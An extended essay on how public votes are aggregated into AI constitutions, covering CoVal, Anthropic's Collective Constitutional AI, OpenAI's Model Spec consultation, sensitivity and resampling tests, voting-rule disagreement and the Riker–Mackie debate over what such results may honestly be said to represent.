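With CoVal's exponent, the criterion that 16 people rated counts slightly more. If its average rating were 4 instead of 6, it would contribute only 8, and one enthusiastic author would outweigh all 16. The exponent protects unusual ideas, but it also gives a lot of influence to people who choose to write something. Hitzig and colleagues say their formula is not the only way to combine the ratings, or necessarily the best, and they published the data so others could try alternatives.

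The short version keeps up to four criteria per prompt. A language model, with human review, rewrites all the criteria as things to do, merges similar ones, and selects the highest-rated ones that are compatible with one another. About 95% of prompts end up with four. Each criterion counts equally, so a response that meets three of the four scores 75%.

Some disagreements disappear in this step. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes requests to explain the Islamic context and discuss gender equality, but also a request to stick to the economic advantages and avoid moral or religious commentary. The short list requires the model to mention gender equality and drops the request to stick to economics. Its four criteria are compatible with each other, but they favor one side of the disagreement.

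Compatibility is also a matter of judgement. For a parent who wanted to talk to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", the short list includes instructions to avoid personal opinions and to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would see a conflict between these.

To test both versions, the researchers recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. Each person ranked three responses to each of up to 20 prompts from a set of 140. The researchers averaged these rankings into one crowd ranking per prompt and compared it with the CoVal scores. The full version's scores matched the crowd's order for 75% of pairs of responses, and the short version's for 76%. The two versions gave the same order for about 90% of pairs.

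The short version did as well as the full one despite losing many conflicting views, but the full score makes little use of those views either. If eight people rate "take a clear stance" at 8 and another eight rate it at −8, the average is 0, and removing the criterion would leave the score unchanged. The disagreement is visible in the individual ratings but not in the score.

The crowd ranking also averages out disagreement, so a method can do well on it without representing people who disagree with the majority. Suppose ten people rank two responses, and six prefer the first. A score that favours the first response matches the crowd perfectly but is wrong for the other four people. CoVal's results show a similar gap. Both versions matched the crowd about three-quarters of the time, but they predicted an individual's choice between two responses only a little over 60% of the time.

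The test responses may also have made the two versions look more alike. The three responses were the crowd's earlier favourite and two rewrites of it. The researchers used the full list of criteria for one rewrite and general advice about helpfulness and clarity for the other. None of the three was written to express an opposing view. On the original four responses, which did reflect different opinions, the full version matched the crowd on 61% of pairs and the short version on 58%. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly because the responses differed so much.

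Four criteria seem to predict an average ranking nearly as well as fifteen. Testing whether they are as good for understanding what people want would require predicting the rankings of those who disagreed with the majority. For contested prompts, Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting results for separate groups or under different weightings instead of one definitive ranking.

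## Testing how much the result depends on the procedure

CoVal recommends reporting contested results under several weightings. A convener who has collected votes on rules can go further and vary the whole procedure. They can recount the same votes in every way they would be willing to defend and see which rules get in each time. Nobody has to vote again, so this costs very little compared with recruiting a thousand people.

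### A protocol for recounting

1. Before looking at the votes, list the acceptable options for each step: how many opinion groups to use, which score, what a pass means, how long the list may be, and how to treat similar statements.
2. Choose one option for each step as the main procedure, and check that it reproduces the official result from the raw data.
3. Change one step at a time and record which statements enter or leave.
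4. Run every combination of the options.
5. Sort the statements into those that always, sometimes and never get in, and publish how often each one did.

The test's result depends heavily on the list of options. If the list includes an option nobody would defend, such as drawing statements at random, nearly every statement will fall under "sometimes". If it leaves out a reasonable option, the constitution will seem less dependent on the procedure than it is.

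Software can repeat most of the steps thousands of times, but people have to do the merging. In CCAI, three people merged the statements independently before agreeing on one version. A convener who keeps these separate drafts can run the rest of the procedure on each one to see how much the result depends on the merging, with almost no extra work.

### Eight statements and forty procedures

Suppose 1,000 people vote on all eight statements in the table. The software puts 600 of them in Group A and 400 in Group B, but it could also reasonably split Group A in half. The table shows the percentage of each group that agrees. The share who pass is the same in every group.

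| Statement | Group A, first half | Group A, second half | Group B | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 95 | 95 | 95 | 3 |
| Don't mislead users | 92 | 92 | 90 | 4 |
| Refuse to help with violence | 91 | 91 | 93 | 4 |
| Use plain language | 86 | 86 | 86 | 6 |
| Keep personal details private | 96 | 96 | 76 | 2 |
| Work well with screen readers | 72 | 72 | 72 | 26 |
| Give several sides on politics | 90 | 70 | 85 | 5 |
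| Put individual liberty first | 70 | 70 | 30 | 10 |

The convener's main procedure uses two groups and GAC, counts a pass as not agreeing, and takes the top four statements. These are honesty (0.90), violence (0.85), not misleading users (0.83) and plain language (0.74). Privacy is a close fifth, with 0.73.

| Single change to the main procedure | Effect on the list |
|---|---|
| Split Group A in two | Privacy replaces plain language |
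| Score by overall agreement | Privacy replaces plain language |
| Score by the lowest group's agreement | None |
| Leave passes out of the agreement rates | Screen readers replace plain language |
| Take five statements | Privacy joins |
| Let the two honesty statements share one place | Privacy joins |

None of these changes alone lets in the statement about politics. It gets in if the convener scores by the lowest group's agreement and also takes five statements, because agreement in its lowest group is 80%, compared with 76% for the privacy statement. The protocol also runs combinations because a convener who tested only single changes might conclude that the politics statement never gets in.

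GAC and the lowest-group score can each use two or three groups, and overall agreement doesn't use groups, so there are five ways to score. Combining these with two ways to treat passes, two list lengths and two ways to treat the similar statements gives 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 procedures.

| Statement | Procedures that select it (of 40) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 40 | Always |
| Don't mislead users | 40 | Always |
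| Refuse to help with violence | 40 | Always |
| Use plain language | 33 | Sometimes |
| Work well with screen readers | 21 | Sometimes |
| Keep personal details private | 19 | Sometimes |
| Give several sides on politics | 7 | Sometimes |
| Put individual liberty first | 0 | Never |

The statement about screen readers gets in under all 20 procedures that leave out passes and under only one of the 20 that count them. Whether it gets in therefore depends almost entirely on how the convener decides to interpret a pass. The result for privacy depends on the groups, the score, the passes and the list length.

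These counts depend on which procedures the convener listed, so they are not probabilities. The statement about screen readers has a count of 21 partly because the convener listed two ways to treat passes and gave them equal weight. "Always" means only that a statement got in under every procedure on this list.

Some changes to a list matter little to the participants. Hafid and colleagues judge a selection partly by the share of people who agree with nothing in it. That share would be close to zero in an exercise with as much agreement as CCAI, so it is more useful to measure how much of the list the average member of each group agrees with. In the example, the average member of either group agrees with 91% of the main list. If privacy replaces plain language, the figure rises to 93.5% in Group A and falls to 88.5% in Group B. Different lists can also lead to similar judgements of responses,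 as CoVal's full and short versions did.

### Applying the protocol to CCAI

Huang and colleagues recommended sensitivity analyses of their own choices. They also published the anonymised votes and the notebook they used to create the constitution, so other researchers can run these analyses. A literature search found no published reanalysis of the votes, though one may exist. We therefore don't yet know how many of CCAI's 75 principles would remain after a reasonable change of procedure.

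A test of how much the result depends on the procedure should start by reproducing the original groups, median score and cut-off, although an analysis of the raw data behind Anthropic's chart of the groups will not match them exactly. The number of groups is an obvious thing to vary next, since it often changed when Gelauff recomputed it for other Polis conversations.

Passes would probably matter for only a few statements, since adjusting the polarisation index for passes barely changed its median. But a statement with many passes could move far up the ranking if they no longer counted against it. Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements people tended to pass on, but say others could use the published data to find out.

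### How much is chance

Recounting the same votes under different procedures shows how much the result depends on the procedure, but not how much it depends on which people happened to vote on each statement. This sampling error would remain even if everyone agreed on the best procedure.

For CCAI, we can estimate it from the published totals. Assume that all 275 statements received the same number of votes, about 139 each, and that 65% came from Group A and 35% from Group B. That makes 90 votes from Group A and 49 from Group B. If 85% of each group really agrees with a statement, its true GAC is 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.7225, almost exactly the cut-off. The typical error, which statisticians call the standard error, is:

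- for Group A's agreement rate, √(0.85 × 0.15 / 90) = 0.038
- for Group B's agreement rate, √(0.85 × 0.15 / 49) = 0.051
- for their product, √((0.85 × 0.038)² + (0.85 × 0.051)²) = 0.054

The last line multiplies each group's error by the other group's agreement rate, because a change in one rate changes the product by that change times the other rate. The score will usually be within two standard errors of the true score, so this statement could easily score anywhere from 0.62 to 0.83. A statement with a true score of 0.77, well above the cut-off, would still fall below it about 18% of the time.

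Comparing two statements is even harder, since both scores contain errors. If different people voted on each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.076. When one statement's true score is 0.75 and the other's is 0.70, the votes will rank them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Many statements probably scored close to CCAI's cut-off, so chance likely determined whether some of them were included.

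Statements submitted late usually get fewer votes, so it is unrealistic to assume that every statement gets the same number. The table shows how the error changes with the number of votes.

| Votes on the statement | Standard error of GAC | Usual range of scores if the true score is 0.7225 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.101 | 0.53 to 0.92 |
| 139 | 0.054 | 0.62 to 0.83 |
| 400 | 0.032 | 0.66 to 0.79 |
| 1,002 | 0.020 | 0.68 to 0.76 |

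The last row gives the error if every participant voted on the statement. That error is about as large as the distance between CCAI's median and its cut-off. It applies to claims about a wider public that the participants represent. For claims about only the 1,002 participants, a complete set of votes would leave no sampling error, and 139 votes leave a standard error of 0.050.

The calculation also treats the opinion groups as known, although the software works them out from the same votes. Resampling, also known as bootstrapping, can include that uncertainty:

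1. Draw 1,002 participants at random from the original 1,002, putting each one back before the next draw. Some people will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Give each of them all their original votes, then sort them into groups, score the statements and select the list again.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each statement gets in.

Resampling whole people rather than single votes is important because one person's answers are related. Similarly, Gelauff calculates margins of error by resampling whole Polis conversations, because people in the same conversation have a lot in common.

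A convener can run this for each procedure in the sensitivity test. In the example with eight statements, the statement about plain language scores only 0.01 higher than the one about privacy under the main procedure, and each score has a standard error of about 0.02. More voters would help separate the two. They would not settle where the statement about screen readers ranks, because that depends on whether a pass should count against a rule, and more votes can't determine that.

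Neither test corrects for the people whom the screening questions kept out, since they are missing from every resample too.

### How often voting rules disagree

A convener choosing which rules to test needs some idea of which ones tend to give different results. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, compared the lists that 14 rules select from the same ballots. Most of the ballots were simulated. In each election, 50 voters ranked five, six or seven options. For rules that need approvals, each voter approved as many of their top options as there were places on the list.

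Their measure of difference is 0 when two rules choose the same list and 1 when the lists overlap as little as possible. For a list of three options out of seven, it is the share of the list that changes from one rule to the other. The table gives averages for elections with seven options, across all list lengths and types of voters.

| Rules compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Most approvals and Proportional Approval Voting | 0.065 |
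| Proportional Approval Voting and Equal Shares | 0.086 |
| Most approvals and Equal Shares | 0.130 |
| Most approvals and Borda count | 0.248 |
| Most approvals and plurality | 0.417 |
| Most approvals and Chamberlin–Courant | 0.487 |
| Any rule and a random list | 0.714 |

A difference of 0.065 on a list of three would mean one changed option in about every five elections. Proportional rules therefore often chose nearly the same list as a simple count of approvals. The simple count doesn't guarantee justified representation, but it almost never violated it. The 27-statement example was designed to make the two approaches choose different lists, but the tests on Polis datasets showed that real votes can do so too.

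Chamberlin–Courant is designed to give as many voters as possible at least one option they approve of. Many lists can tie on this measure, and the basic version chooses between them alphabetically. Caiata and colleagues also tested a version that breaks ties by counting how many voters approve of at least two options on the list, then three, and so on. This change reduced the difference between the Chamberlin–Courant list and the most-approvals list from 0.487 to 0.144. The tie-break rule, which a convener might leave at the software's default, therefore affected the result more than the choice between proportional and simple approval voting did.

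This could be a problem for a constitution. When participants agree with most statements, as CCAI's did, almost any list of statements includes something each person approves of, so the tie-break would determine nearly all of the constitution's content.

We can't use these averages to estimate how many of CCAI's principles would change, because they come from rankings of seven options, while CCAI had 275 statements and most of the votes were missing. But they suggest that a sensitivity test should include rules with different aims. A convener who compares three ways of finding the most popular statements and gets the same list each time has learned little about what a proportional or cross-group rule would select.

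### Choosing the rule that gives the most consistent results

If the rules disagree, a convener still has to pick one. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) propose using the votes themselves to choose. Their method, Aggregation by Consistency, randomly splits the voters into two halves and applies each candidate rule to both halves separately. It repeats this with new random splits and picks the rule whose two results differ least on average. They reason that a good rule should give about the same result if the exercise were repeated with similar people.

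For a constitution, a convener could split 1,002 participants into two halves of 501, use each rule to build one list from each half, and count the principles that the rule's two lists share. If GAC's lists shared 50 of 75 principles on average and overall agreement's shared 60, the convener would choose overall agreement under this method.

Berker and colleagues tried the method on rankings from 25 US city elections, with between 2,477 and 262,312 voters. They measured how much two results differed by counting the pairs of candidates that the results put in a different order. In 21 of the elections, at least one rule gave identical rankings for both halves in every split they tried, but it was not the same rule each time. Instant runoff, which all of these elections had used, was the least consistent rule in some of them.

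With few votes per item, even the best rule can be unreliable. The researchers also used reviewers' scores for 119 proposals to use a telescope, each with six to eight scores. Ranking the proposals by their mean score was the most consistent method, but the rankings from the two halves still disagreed on the order of about 36% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Using only each proposal's highest score raised the disagreement to 41%, and using only its lowest raised it to 44%.

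In CCAI, each half would have about 70 votes per statement, so the lists from the two halves would differ more than lists from two full repeats of the exercise. A rule that does best with half the votes also might not do best with all of them.

The method can also rank an option lower when more people support it, because the added support may make the method switch to a different rule. Berker and colleagues prove that this can happen with any method of picking rules that treats voters alike and reverses the chosen rule when every ballot is reversed, even if none of the candidate rules has the problem itself. Their experiments suggest that it rarely happens. Still, a convener would struggle to explain to participants that a principle was dropped because more of them had voted for it.

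One advantage is that a convener can commit to the method before seeing any votes, which prevents them from choosing the rule that produces the constitution they prefer. They still choose the candidates, however.

### Why a consistent rule can be unfair

A rule that ignores the votes and always returns Anthropic's own constitution would be perfectly consistent. Berker and colleagues exclude such rules by considering only those that treat all voters alike and all options alike. They also count ties as partial disagreement, since otherwise a rule that declared everything tied would rank as the most consistent.

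These conditions do not protect minorities. In the 27-statement example, net approval selected nothing the smaller group wanted. It would do the same in almost every random half, so it would score very well on consistency.

Judging rules by their consistency can count against those that protect small groups. With 139 voters and 85% agreement, the standard error of overall agreement is 3 percentage points. For a group that makes up 5% of the voters, or about seven people, it is 13 points. A rule that gives this group a veto will therefore produce less stable results than a rule that lets the majority outvote it. Recruiting more people from the small group is a better remedy than ignoring it.

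A convener should decide which aggregation procedures are fair enough to use before measuring consistency, and then use consistency to choose among them. For example, if the convener has promised that no group will have to accept a rule it strongly opposes, they should consider only procedures that guarantee this.

### Asking people to judge the result

None of these calculations can show whether participants recognise the finished constitution as theirs. The simplest way to find out is to ask them to ratify the final text, after merging and rewording. Konya and colleagues held such a public vote on their finished policies.

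A single yes-or-no vote on a text can't show that people prefer it to others, but the sensitivity test can supply alternatives to compare it with. In the example with eight statements, every procedure selects the two honesty statements and the one on violence, so the convener could ask participants which of the remaining statements to add. If all 1,002 CCAI participants had voted again on the statements near the cut-off, the standard error of each score would have fallen from about 0.054 to 0.020.

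A convener can also compare whole constitutions by showing each participant one of two versions, chosen at random. If 500 people see each version and about 75% of each group approves, the difference between the two approval rates has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. A gap of less than about 5 points could easily be chance, so comparing two similar constitutions may require a larger sample. Asking each person to read both and choose one is usually a more sensitive test, though it takes longer.

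Asking people which voting rule they prefer is less useful once they know the outcome. Berker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which voters often preferred the rules that helped their favourite candidate. Participants can judge a procedure more impartially if the convener explains it before anyone knows what it will select.

A randomised trial has already tested whether people notice the choice of algorithm. Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared three ways of reducing a discussion to a few comments:

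- Polis's own summary, which uses its opinion groups
- an algorithm inspired by social choice theory, intended to represent all perspectives
- an algorithm inspired by abstract argumentation, intended to keep the comments within each perspective from contradicting one another

Abstract argumentation represents which arguments conflict. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) shows how to combine it with votes. People approve arguments, and the method looks for consistent points of view that together represent the voters.

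Participants in Venkat's trial came from a nationally representative sample and rated how well the summaries represented their concerns. The social choice algorithm consistently did better than Polis's method. The thesis's abstract doesn't give the size of the difference or the number of participants, so a convener can't judge from it how much difference to expect. Venkat cautions that the algorithm needs more theoretical work before it is fully suited to real use.

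The trial assigned people to summaries at random, so it is better evidence about the algorithms than a comparison of separate Polis conversations would be. Its results are a good reason to include a social choice rule in any sensitivity test. But the trial only tested summaries, and people who are happy to see opposing opinions side by side in a summary may not want a chatbot trained on both.

People may feel represented without having influence, for example when a warmly worded statement doesn't change the model's behaviour. A high average rating can also hide a small group that feels ignored. A trial of constitutions should therefore report ratings for each group, ask people which rules they would remove or add, and let them judge responses from models trained on each version.

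## Deciding what may honestly be said of the result

A convener who has recounted the votes in every reasonable way must still describe the constitution in a sentence or two, and most people will read nothing else about it. A convener who calls it "the public's values" is claiming much more than a table of votes can show. According to one influential view in political science, no such phrase could ever be true.

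### Riker's argument

William Riker set out this view in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). By "populism", Riker meant the theory that voting reveals what the people want and that the government should then do it. One part of the argument applies directly to public constitutions:

1. Every voting method breaks some reasonable standard of fairness, so none is uniquely right.
2. Different methods can produce different outcomes from the same preferences.
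3. The outcome therefore depends on the method as well as on the voters, and nobody can call it the will of the people.

*Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) quotes Riker's conclusion that the outcome is sometimes "as much an artifact of morally imperfect methods" as of what people truly want. *Can Populism Be Defended?* explains that Riker called a result arbitrary if it could not reflect the true structure of people's preferences, even if it was predictable. The blog post *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, which rejects Riker's argument, quotes his verdict that populism fails "merely because it is empty".

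Kurrild-Klitgaard retells one of Riker's real examples, in which scientists ranked possible sets of spacecraft trajectories. One set won under two voting methods, another won under two others, and a third would have won under plurality. The voters were experts ranking a concrete list, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why the methods disagreed.

The argument is much weaker with only two options. Riker accepted that majority rule is fair in that case, but objected that somebody first has to reduce the options to two. A vote for or against a single statement is close to a two-option choice. If 95% of voters agree that a chatbot should be honest, every sensible method will count that as support. The difficulty starts when a convener has to choose among popular statements, as CCAI's conveners did when they reduced 275 statements to 75 principles.

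Riker still thought elections were worth having, because voters can use them to remove officials. CCAI's participants could not remove anyone at Anthropic, so that defence doesn't apply to a public constitution.

### How often fair rules disagree

Riker's most thorough critic was the political scientist Gerry Mackie. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie wrote that the main trend in American political science was to see democracy as "chaotic, arbitrary, meaningless, and impossible". He argued that reasonable voting rules usually produce the same result when preferences are realistic rather than invented. Patty and Penn's *Debates Surrounding Social Choice* (2015) says that Mackie's 500-page book tries to refute virtually every published claim that a voting paradox has occurred in practice.

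Evidence from elections is hard to interpret. A University of Chicago summary of research reports that virtually all real elections have a candidate who would beat each of the others head-to-head. Pairwise majority therefore nearly always produces a winner, but plurality or a runoff may choose someone else. Kurrild-Klitgaard discusses Romania's 2009 presidential election, in which Traian Băsescu won the runoff by 50.33% to 49.66%. An analysis of polls suggests that Sorin Oprescu, who did not reach the runoff, would probably have won under approval voting. But the voters did not give full rankings, so nobody can recount the election under other rules.

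Riker thought that we usually can't know when the method has determined the result, but a convener who keeps the votes can often find out by recounting them under other procedures. Riker's argument gives no reason to doubt a principle that gets in under every defensible procedure, but it does apply to one that gets in only when passes aren't counted.

Mackie's reply therefore applies better to some principles in a constitution than to others. An election usually has a few serious candidates, whereas CCAI's cut-off fell among many statements with similar scores. I expect that a principle like honesty would be included under any reasonable procedure, as Mackie would argue, but that the inclusion of the seventy-fifth principle on the list depended on the procedure, as Riker would argue.

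### What the votes are for

Coleman and Ferejohn (1986), in *Democracy and social choice*, questioned Riker's assumption about what voting is for. Votes can be judgments about what would be right for everyone, not only wants that a method adds up into a collective will. If they are judgments, the result is fallible evidence of what is right. Mackie (2006), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, describes such replies as defending voting as a way to approximate an independent standard of justice. On this view, when two rules give different results, at least one result is wrong, but there is still a right answer.

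The Condorcet jury theorem formalizes this idea. Suppose 139 people, about as many as voted on an average CCAI statement, judge independently whether a rule would be good for everyone. If each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 88% of the time. With 1,001 people, it will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each has only a 45% chance, the majority of 139 will be right 12% of the time, and adding people lowers that figure further. The calculation also assumes independent judgments, which people who share a misconception don't make.

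It is unclear whether CCAI's participants were making judgments of this kind. Huang and colleagues told them the aim was an AI that behaved in line with the public's values, which people could take as an invitation to state either a preference or a judgment. Someone who asks for a friendly chatbot may just be describing what they enjoy. The team also acknowledges that it could have shown participants examples of model behaviour to help them see what abstract principles lead to in practice.

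A convener who wants to use this defence should ask participants whether a rule would be good for everyone affected, and give them enough information to answer. The convener could then honestly claim that participants judged the rule to be best, rather than that they wanted it.

### Whether discussion would help

A third reply is that discussion can change preferences so that they are easier to combine. In *Deliberative Democracy and Social Choice* (1992), David Miller argued that people drop some preferences when they have to defend them in public, and that discussion can split a dispute into questions that a group can settle one at a time. John Dryzek and Christian List developed the idea in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2003), arguing that people who still disagree about the answer may come to agree on what the dispute is about.

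For example, people might come to see three rules about medical questions as points on a scale from cautious to open. If each person ranks the rules by how close those rules are to their own position on the scale, nobody will put the middle rule last. With an odd number of voters, one rule will then beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote.

The nine voters in the report's first example already rank the rules this way, since none puts the middle rule last, yet plurality, the runoff and pairwise majority still pick three different winners. Discussion can ensure that pairwise majority produces a winner, but the convener still needs a reason to prefer that method. One good reason is that no majority would prefer another option on the list to its winner.

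This defence doesn't apply to CCAI or OpenAI's 2025 exercise anyway. CCAI's participants could vote and write statements but couldn't reply to one another. Huang and colleagues write that discussion might have produced "a more reflective public voice". OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged behaviours in isolation. They could, for instance, give an opinion on erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the model.

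### Agreement without discussion

The lack of discussion also affects which words a convener should use to describe the result. In *Computing consensus*, a study in linguistic anthropology, Connor (2026) argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus". Connor writes that people ordinarily reach a consensus by talking, whereas the makers of Polis treat it as a pattern already present in the votes that software can reveal.

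Connor began with a complaint from Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association near Amsterdam, that Polis reported consensus between statements unrelated in substance. The association had tried Polis once and decided not to continue, partly over data protection.

Connor also examines an experiment in which Polis's developers had Claude write statements likely to win consensus, based on a 2018 Polis conversation about improving life in Bowling Green, Kentucky. One of Claude's six statements was that everyone wanted a safe, supportive and thriving community. The residents' own popular statements were much more pointed. Residents agreed by 509 votes to 23 that officials with connections to a project should not vote on it, and by 612 to 29 that traffic needed to improve, especially on Scottsville Road. Connor argues that Claude's versions smoothed over the conflict about who was responsible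 for fixing things.

This evidence is limited to six statements from a 2023 experiment, and no residents voted on them. Connor studied the developers' talks and papers, media coverage and published data, not a group of participants, so the study doesn't show how most people who use Polis understand its results. The Bowling Green votes also show that people can agree overwhelmingly on a specific, critical demand they never discussed with one another, and in this case the vagueness came from the rewriting.

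Connor is right to object to the word "consensus". "Group-aware consensus" is the technical name of a score, but most readers of an announcement will take "consensus" to mean that people worked something out together. "Agreement" is more accurate for CCAI.

### Agreement on each principle and on the whole

Every principle in a constitution can have high public support even if nobody accepts the whole constitution. Suppose people vote on three principles: be frank, be kind and be brief. A third of them approve only of being frank and kind, another third only of being frank and brief, and the rest only of being kind and brief. Each principle has two-thirds support, so majority rule admits all three, but nobody accepts all three.

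Longer lists have the same problem even when support is much higher. The table shows what could happen if every principle has 85% support.

| Number of principles | Average number a person accepts | Smallest possible share who accept all | Share who accept all if opinions are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.55 | 55% | 61% |
| 7 | 5.95 | 0% | 32% |
| 20 | 17 | 0% | 4% |
| 95 | 80.75 | 0% | 0.00002% |

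The third column comes from adding up the people who object. If a different 15% object to each of three principles, 45% of people object to at least one. With seven principles, everyone could object to at least one.

CCAI's constitution contained 95 ideas. If each had 85% support, the average person would accept about 81 of them, but the share of people who accept all 95 could be anywhere from zero to 85%. It would be 85% if the same 15% of people rejected every idea. To guarantee that half of the people accept all 95, a convener would need about 99.5% support for each.

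We can't determine from CCAI's votes where in this range the true value lies. The constitution draws on about 113 of the 275 available statements, and a participant who cast 38 votes would typically have voted on about 16 of those 113. The votes therefore contain almost no direct evidence of any participant's opinion of the constitution as a whole.

They do support a weaker claim. With two groups of about the sizes in CCAI's chart, a statement needed at least roughly 80% agreement overall to pass the cut-off. On average, then, people withheld agreement from at most a fifth of the accepted statements. If more than 40% of people had withheld it from at least half of them, the average would have been higher than a fifth. So at least 60% of participants probably agreed with more than half of the statements. (This assumes that the people who saw each statement were typical of all participants,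 and it ignores sampling error.)

A person can also reject one principle and still accept the constitution. In the Collective Dialogues project, more people supported the medical policy as a whole than supported its least popular clauses. In the example with p, q and r, everyone might accept a constitution with two principles they like and one they don't, or everyone might refuse it, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

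Christian List and Philip Pettit studied a closely related problem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), an early paper on judgment aggregation. Suppose three reviewers agree that a response is acceptable only if it is both accurate and kind.

| | Accurate? | Kind? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
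| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the rule that all three accept. List and Pettit proved that no method can always avoid such contradictions if it allows every consistent set of answers, treats everyone alike, and settles every question in the same way, using only the answers to that question.

A group can avoid the contradiction by deciding which answers take priority. The response is acceptable if the reviewers vote on accuracy and kindness and derive acceptability from those results, but not if they vote only on acceptability. CCAI's conveners did the equivalent of the first when they collected votes on individual statements and built the constitution from them. Separate votes on unrelated statements raise no contradiction by themselves. The problem returns when the convener says that participants accept the constitution,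 because whether they accept it is a further question that depends on their answers to all the others.

Ingham (2013) connects this problem with the voting paradoxes that Riker used to argue against populism and for a liberal theory of democracy. Pettit thinks that paradoxes like the reviewers' are evidence against direct democracy as Rousseau imagined it, but support a republican theory, in which citizens share control over their government and can contest what it does.

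### What each claim needs

A convener can make some claims from the vote counts alone, but other claims need evidence that few conveners collect. The table starts with the most modest claim.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Is it justified for CCAI? |
|---|---|---|
| "Most participants who voted on this sentence agreed with it" | The exact sentence, the number of voters, and the shares who agreed, disagreed and passed | Yes, for every statement that passed the cut-off |
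| "People with different outlooks agreed with it" | The agreement rate in each group, and groups that stay much the same under other reasonable methods | Plausible, but the stability of the groups is unknown |
| "Most participants agreed with most of what we selected" | High agreement on every selected statement, from typical participants | Probably, for the statements before merging |
| "Participants agreed with this principle" | A vote on the final wording | Only if the editing kept the meaning |
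| "This principle is here because of the votes, not our method" | Selection under every procedure the convener would defend, and in nearly all resamples | Unknown |
| "Participants accept this constitution" | A vote on the complete text | No |
| "Participants prefer this constitution" | A comparison with serious alternatives | No |
| "This is the public's constitution" | Acceptance by a representative sample that had time to discuss the text and the power to change or reject it | No |

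Replacing "participants" with "Americans" makes any of these claims stronger, because the convener then needs a sample that could represent Americans, which CCAI's screening questions rule out. The claim that a model follows the constitution is separate and requires tests of the model's behaviour.

The last row's requirement that the public have power is a judgment, and some people would require less. But a company could write a document that matched public opinion perfectly and still be free to replace it the next day. Calling that document the public's constitution would be odd, since the public could neither adopt it nor keep it.

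An accurate short description of CCAI might be: "About 1,000 US adults who follow generative AI voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. We selected statements that two opinion groups both tended to support, then merged and reworded them. Participants did not vote on the final text." This description is less stirring than "the public's values", but the work is still interesting.

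### The words that Anthropic and OpenAI used

Huang and colleagues, who include Anthropic and CIP staff, describe the public model as the first, to their knowledge, to be fine-tuned with "collectively sourced" principles. This is fair, except that a few principles came from the conveners' own seed statements. Huang and colleagues make a stronger claim when they contrast a developer's principles with "principles chosen by a representative sample of the American public". The participants' votes were essential, but the conveners chose the scoring method, the cut-off and the final wording, and the sample represented only people who followed AI.

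They conclude that the model "seems to reflect some of the preferences and values of everyday Americans". "Seems" and "some" are suitably cautious, but "everyday" is unwarranted given the screening questions.

The conveners also suggest that public participation "could potentially transcend partisan divides". But agreement between two opinion groups is little evidence of agreement between Democrats and Republicans, who may be spread across both. To support even this hedged claim, the conveners would need votes broken down by party.

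The paper's subtitle is "Aligning a Language Model with Public Input". Huang and colleagues define this as making the model's behaviour consistent with a public's preferences, but say they have no direct measure of that consistency, so the subtitle describes an aim. To their credit, they acknowledge this and write that they don't take the responsibility of invoking democratic legitimacy lightly. But far more people will read the title than the caveats, which are in the body of a long paper.

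OpenAI focuses more on how many people agree with its rules than on who wrote them. The opening summary of its 2025 report says people around the world "largely agree with the Spec". But the 80% agreement behind this claim was with a model's rankings of responses, not with the Spec itself. All the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

OpenAI believes that its methods bring the Spec closer to public preferences, but lists as a limitation that, to know for certain, it would have to ask people directly about each proposed change and its effects on the model's behaviour. It also warns that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy, because people find such parts harder to interpret. It could test its belief by asking new participants to compare responses from models that follow the old and new versions, without telling them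 which is which.

In its later account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says that feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". That claim is too strong for the 2025 exercise. It is fair to say that participants influenced the Spec, but they could neither block a change nor require one.

### Fair procedure as a justification

A convener can also accept that no result is the will of the people and defend the process instead. For this defence, Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). In their summary, Gabriel sees the task as finding principles that people widely consider fair, rather than finding the true moral theory and programming it into machines. A fair process, which gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, can justify principles even to people who disagree with them.

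This is the best available answer to Riker, because a procedure can be fair without being the only fair one. Two children who toss a coin for the last slice of cake could have drawn straws instead. The result isn't their common will, but the loser has no good complaint if both agreed to the toss before the coin landed. In the same way, a convener may choose either of two reasonable voting rules before seeing the votes, but not afterwards, because the convener could then pick the winner.

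Huang and colleagues say that CCAI is one possible approach to a fair process because every participant was equally able to express views and vote. That describes participants' formal rights better than their influence. Statements submitted late had less time to collect votes, and CIP alone decided which statements to remove. Anthropic's constitution also determined the length of the public one. None of this looks like an attempt to favour a particular result, but someone whose statement just missed the cut-off could reasonably ask why Anthropic's document should have determined the cut-off. People whom the screening excluded have a stronger complaint, since they had no vote.

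Bachmann and colleagues propose that the public should also help decide the procedure, including how much weight each group of stakeholders gets. A deliberative council with expert advisers could make these decisions, for example, so that developers can't use technical arguments to override the public. The council would need a voting rule too, and choosing that rule seems to raise the same problem again, without end. One practical way to stop this is to ask participants to choose between two procedures by majority vote, since reasonable voting rules agree when there are only two options. Somebody would still have to pick the two procedures, but participants would at least make a decision that the convener now makes alone.

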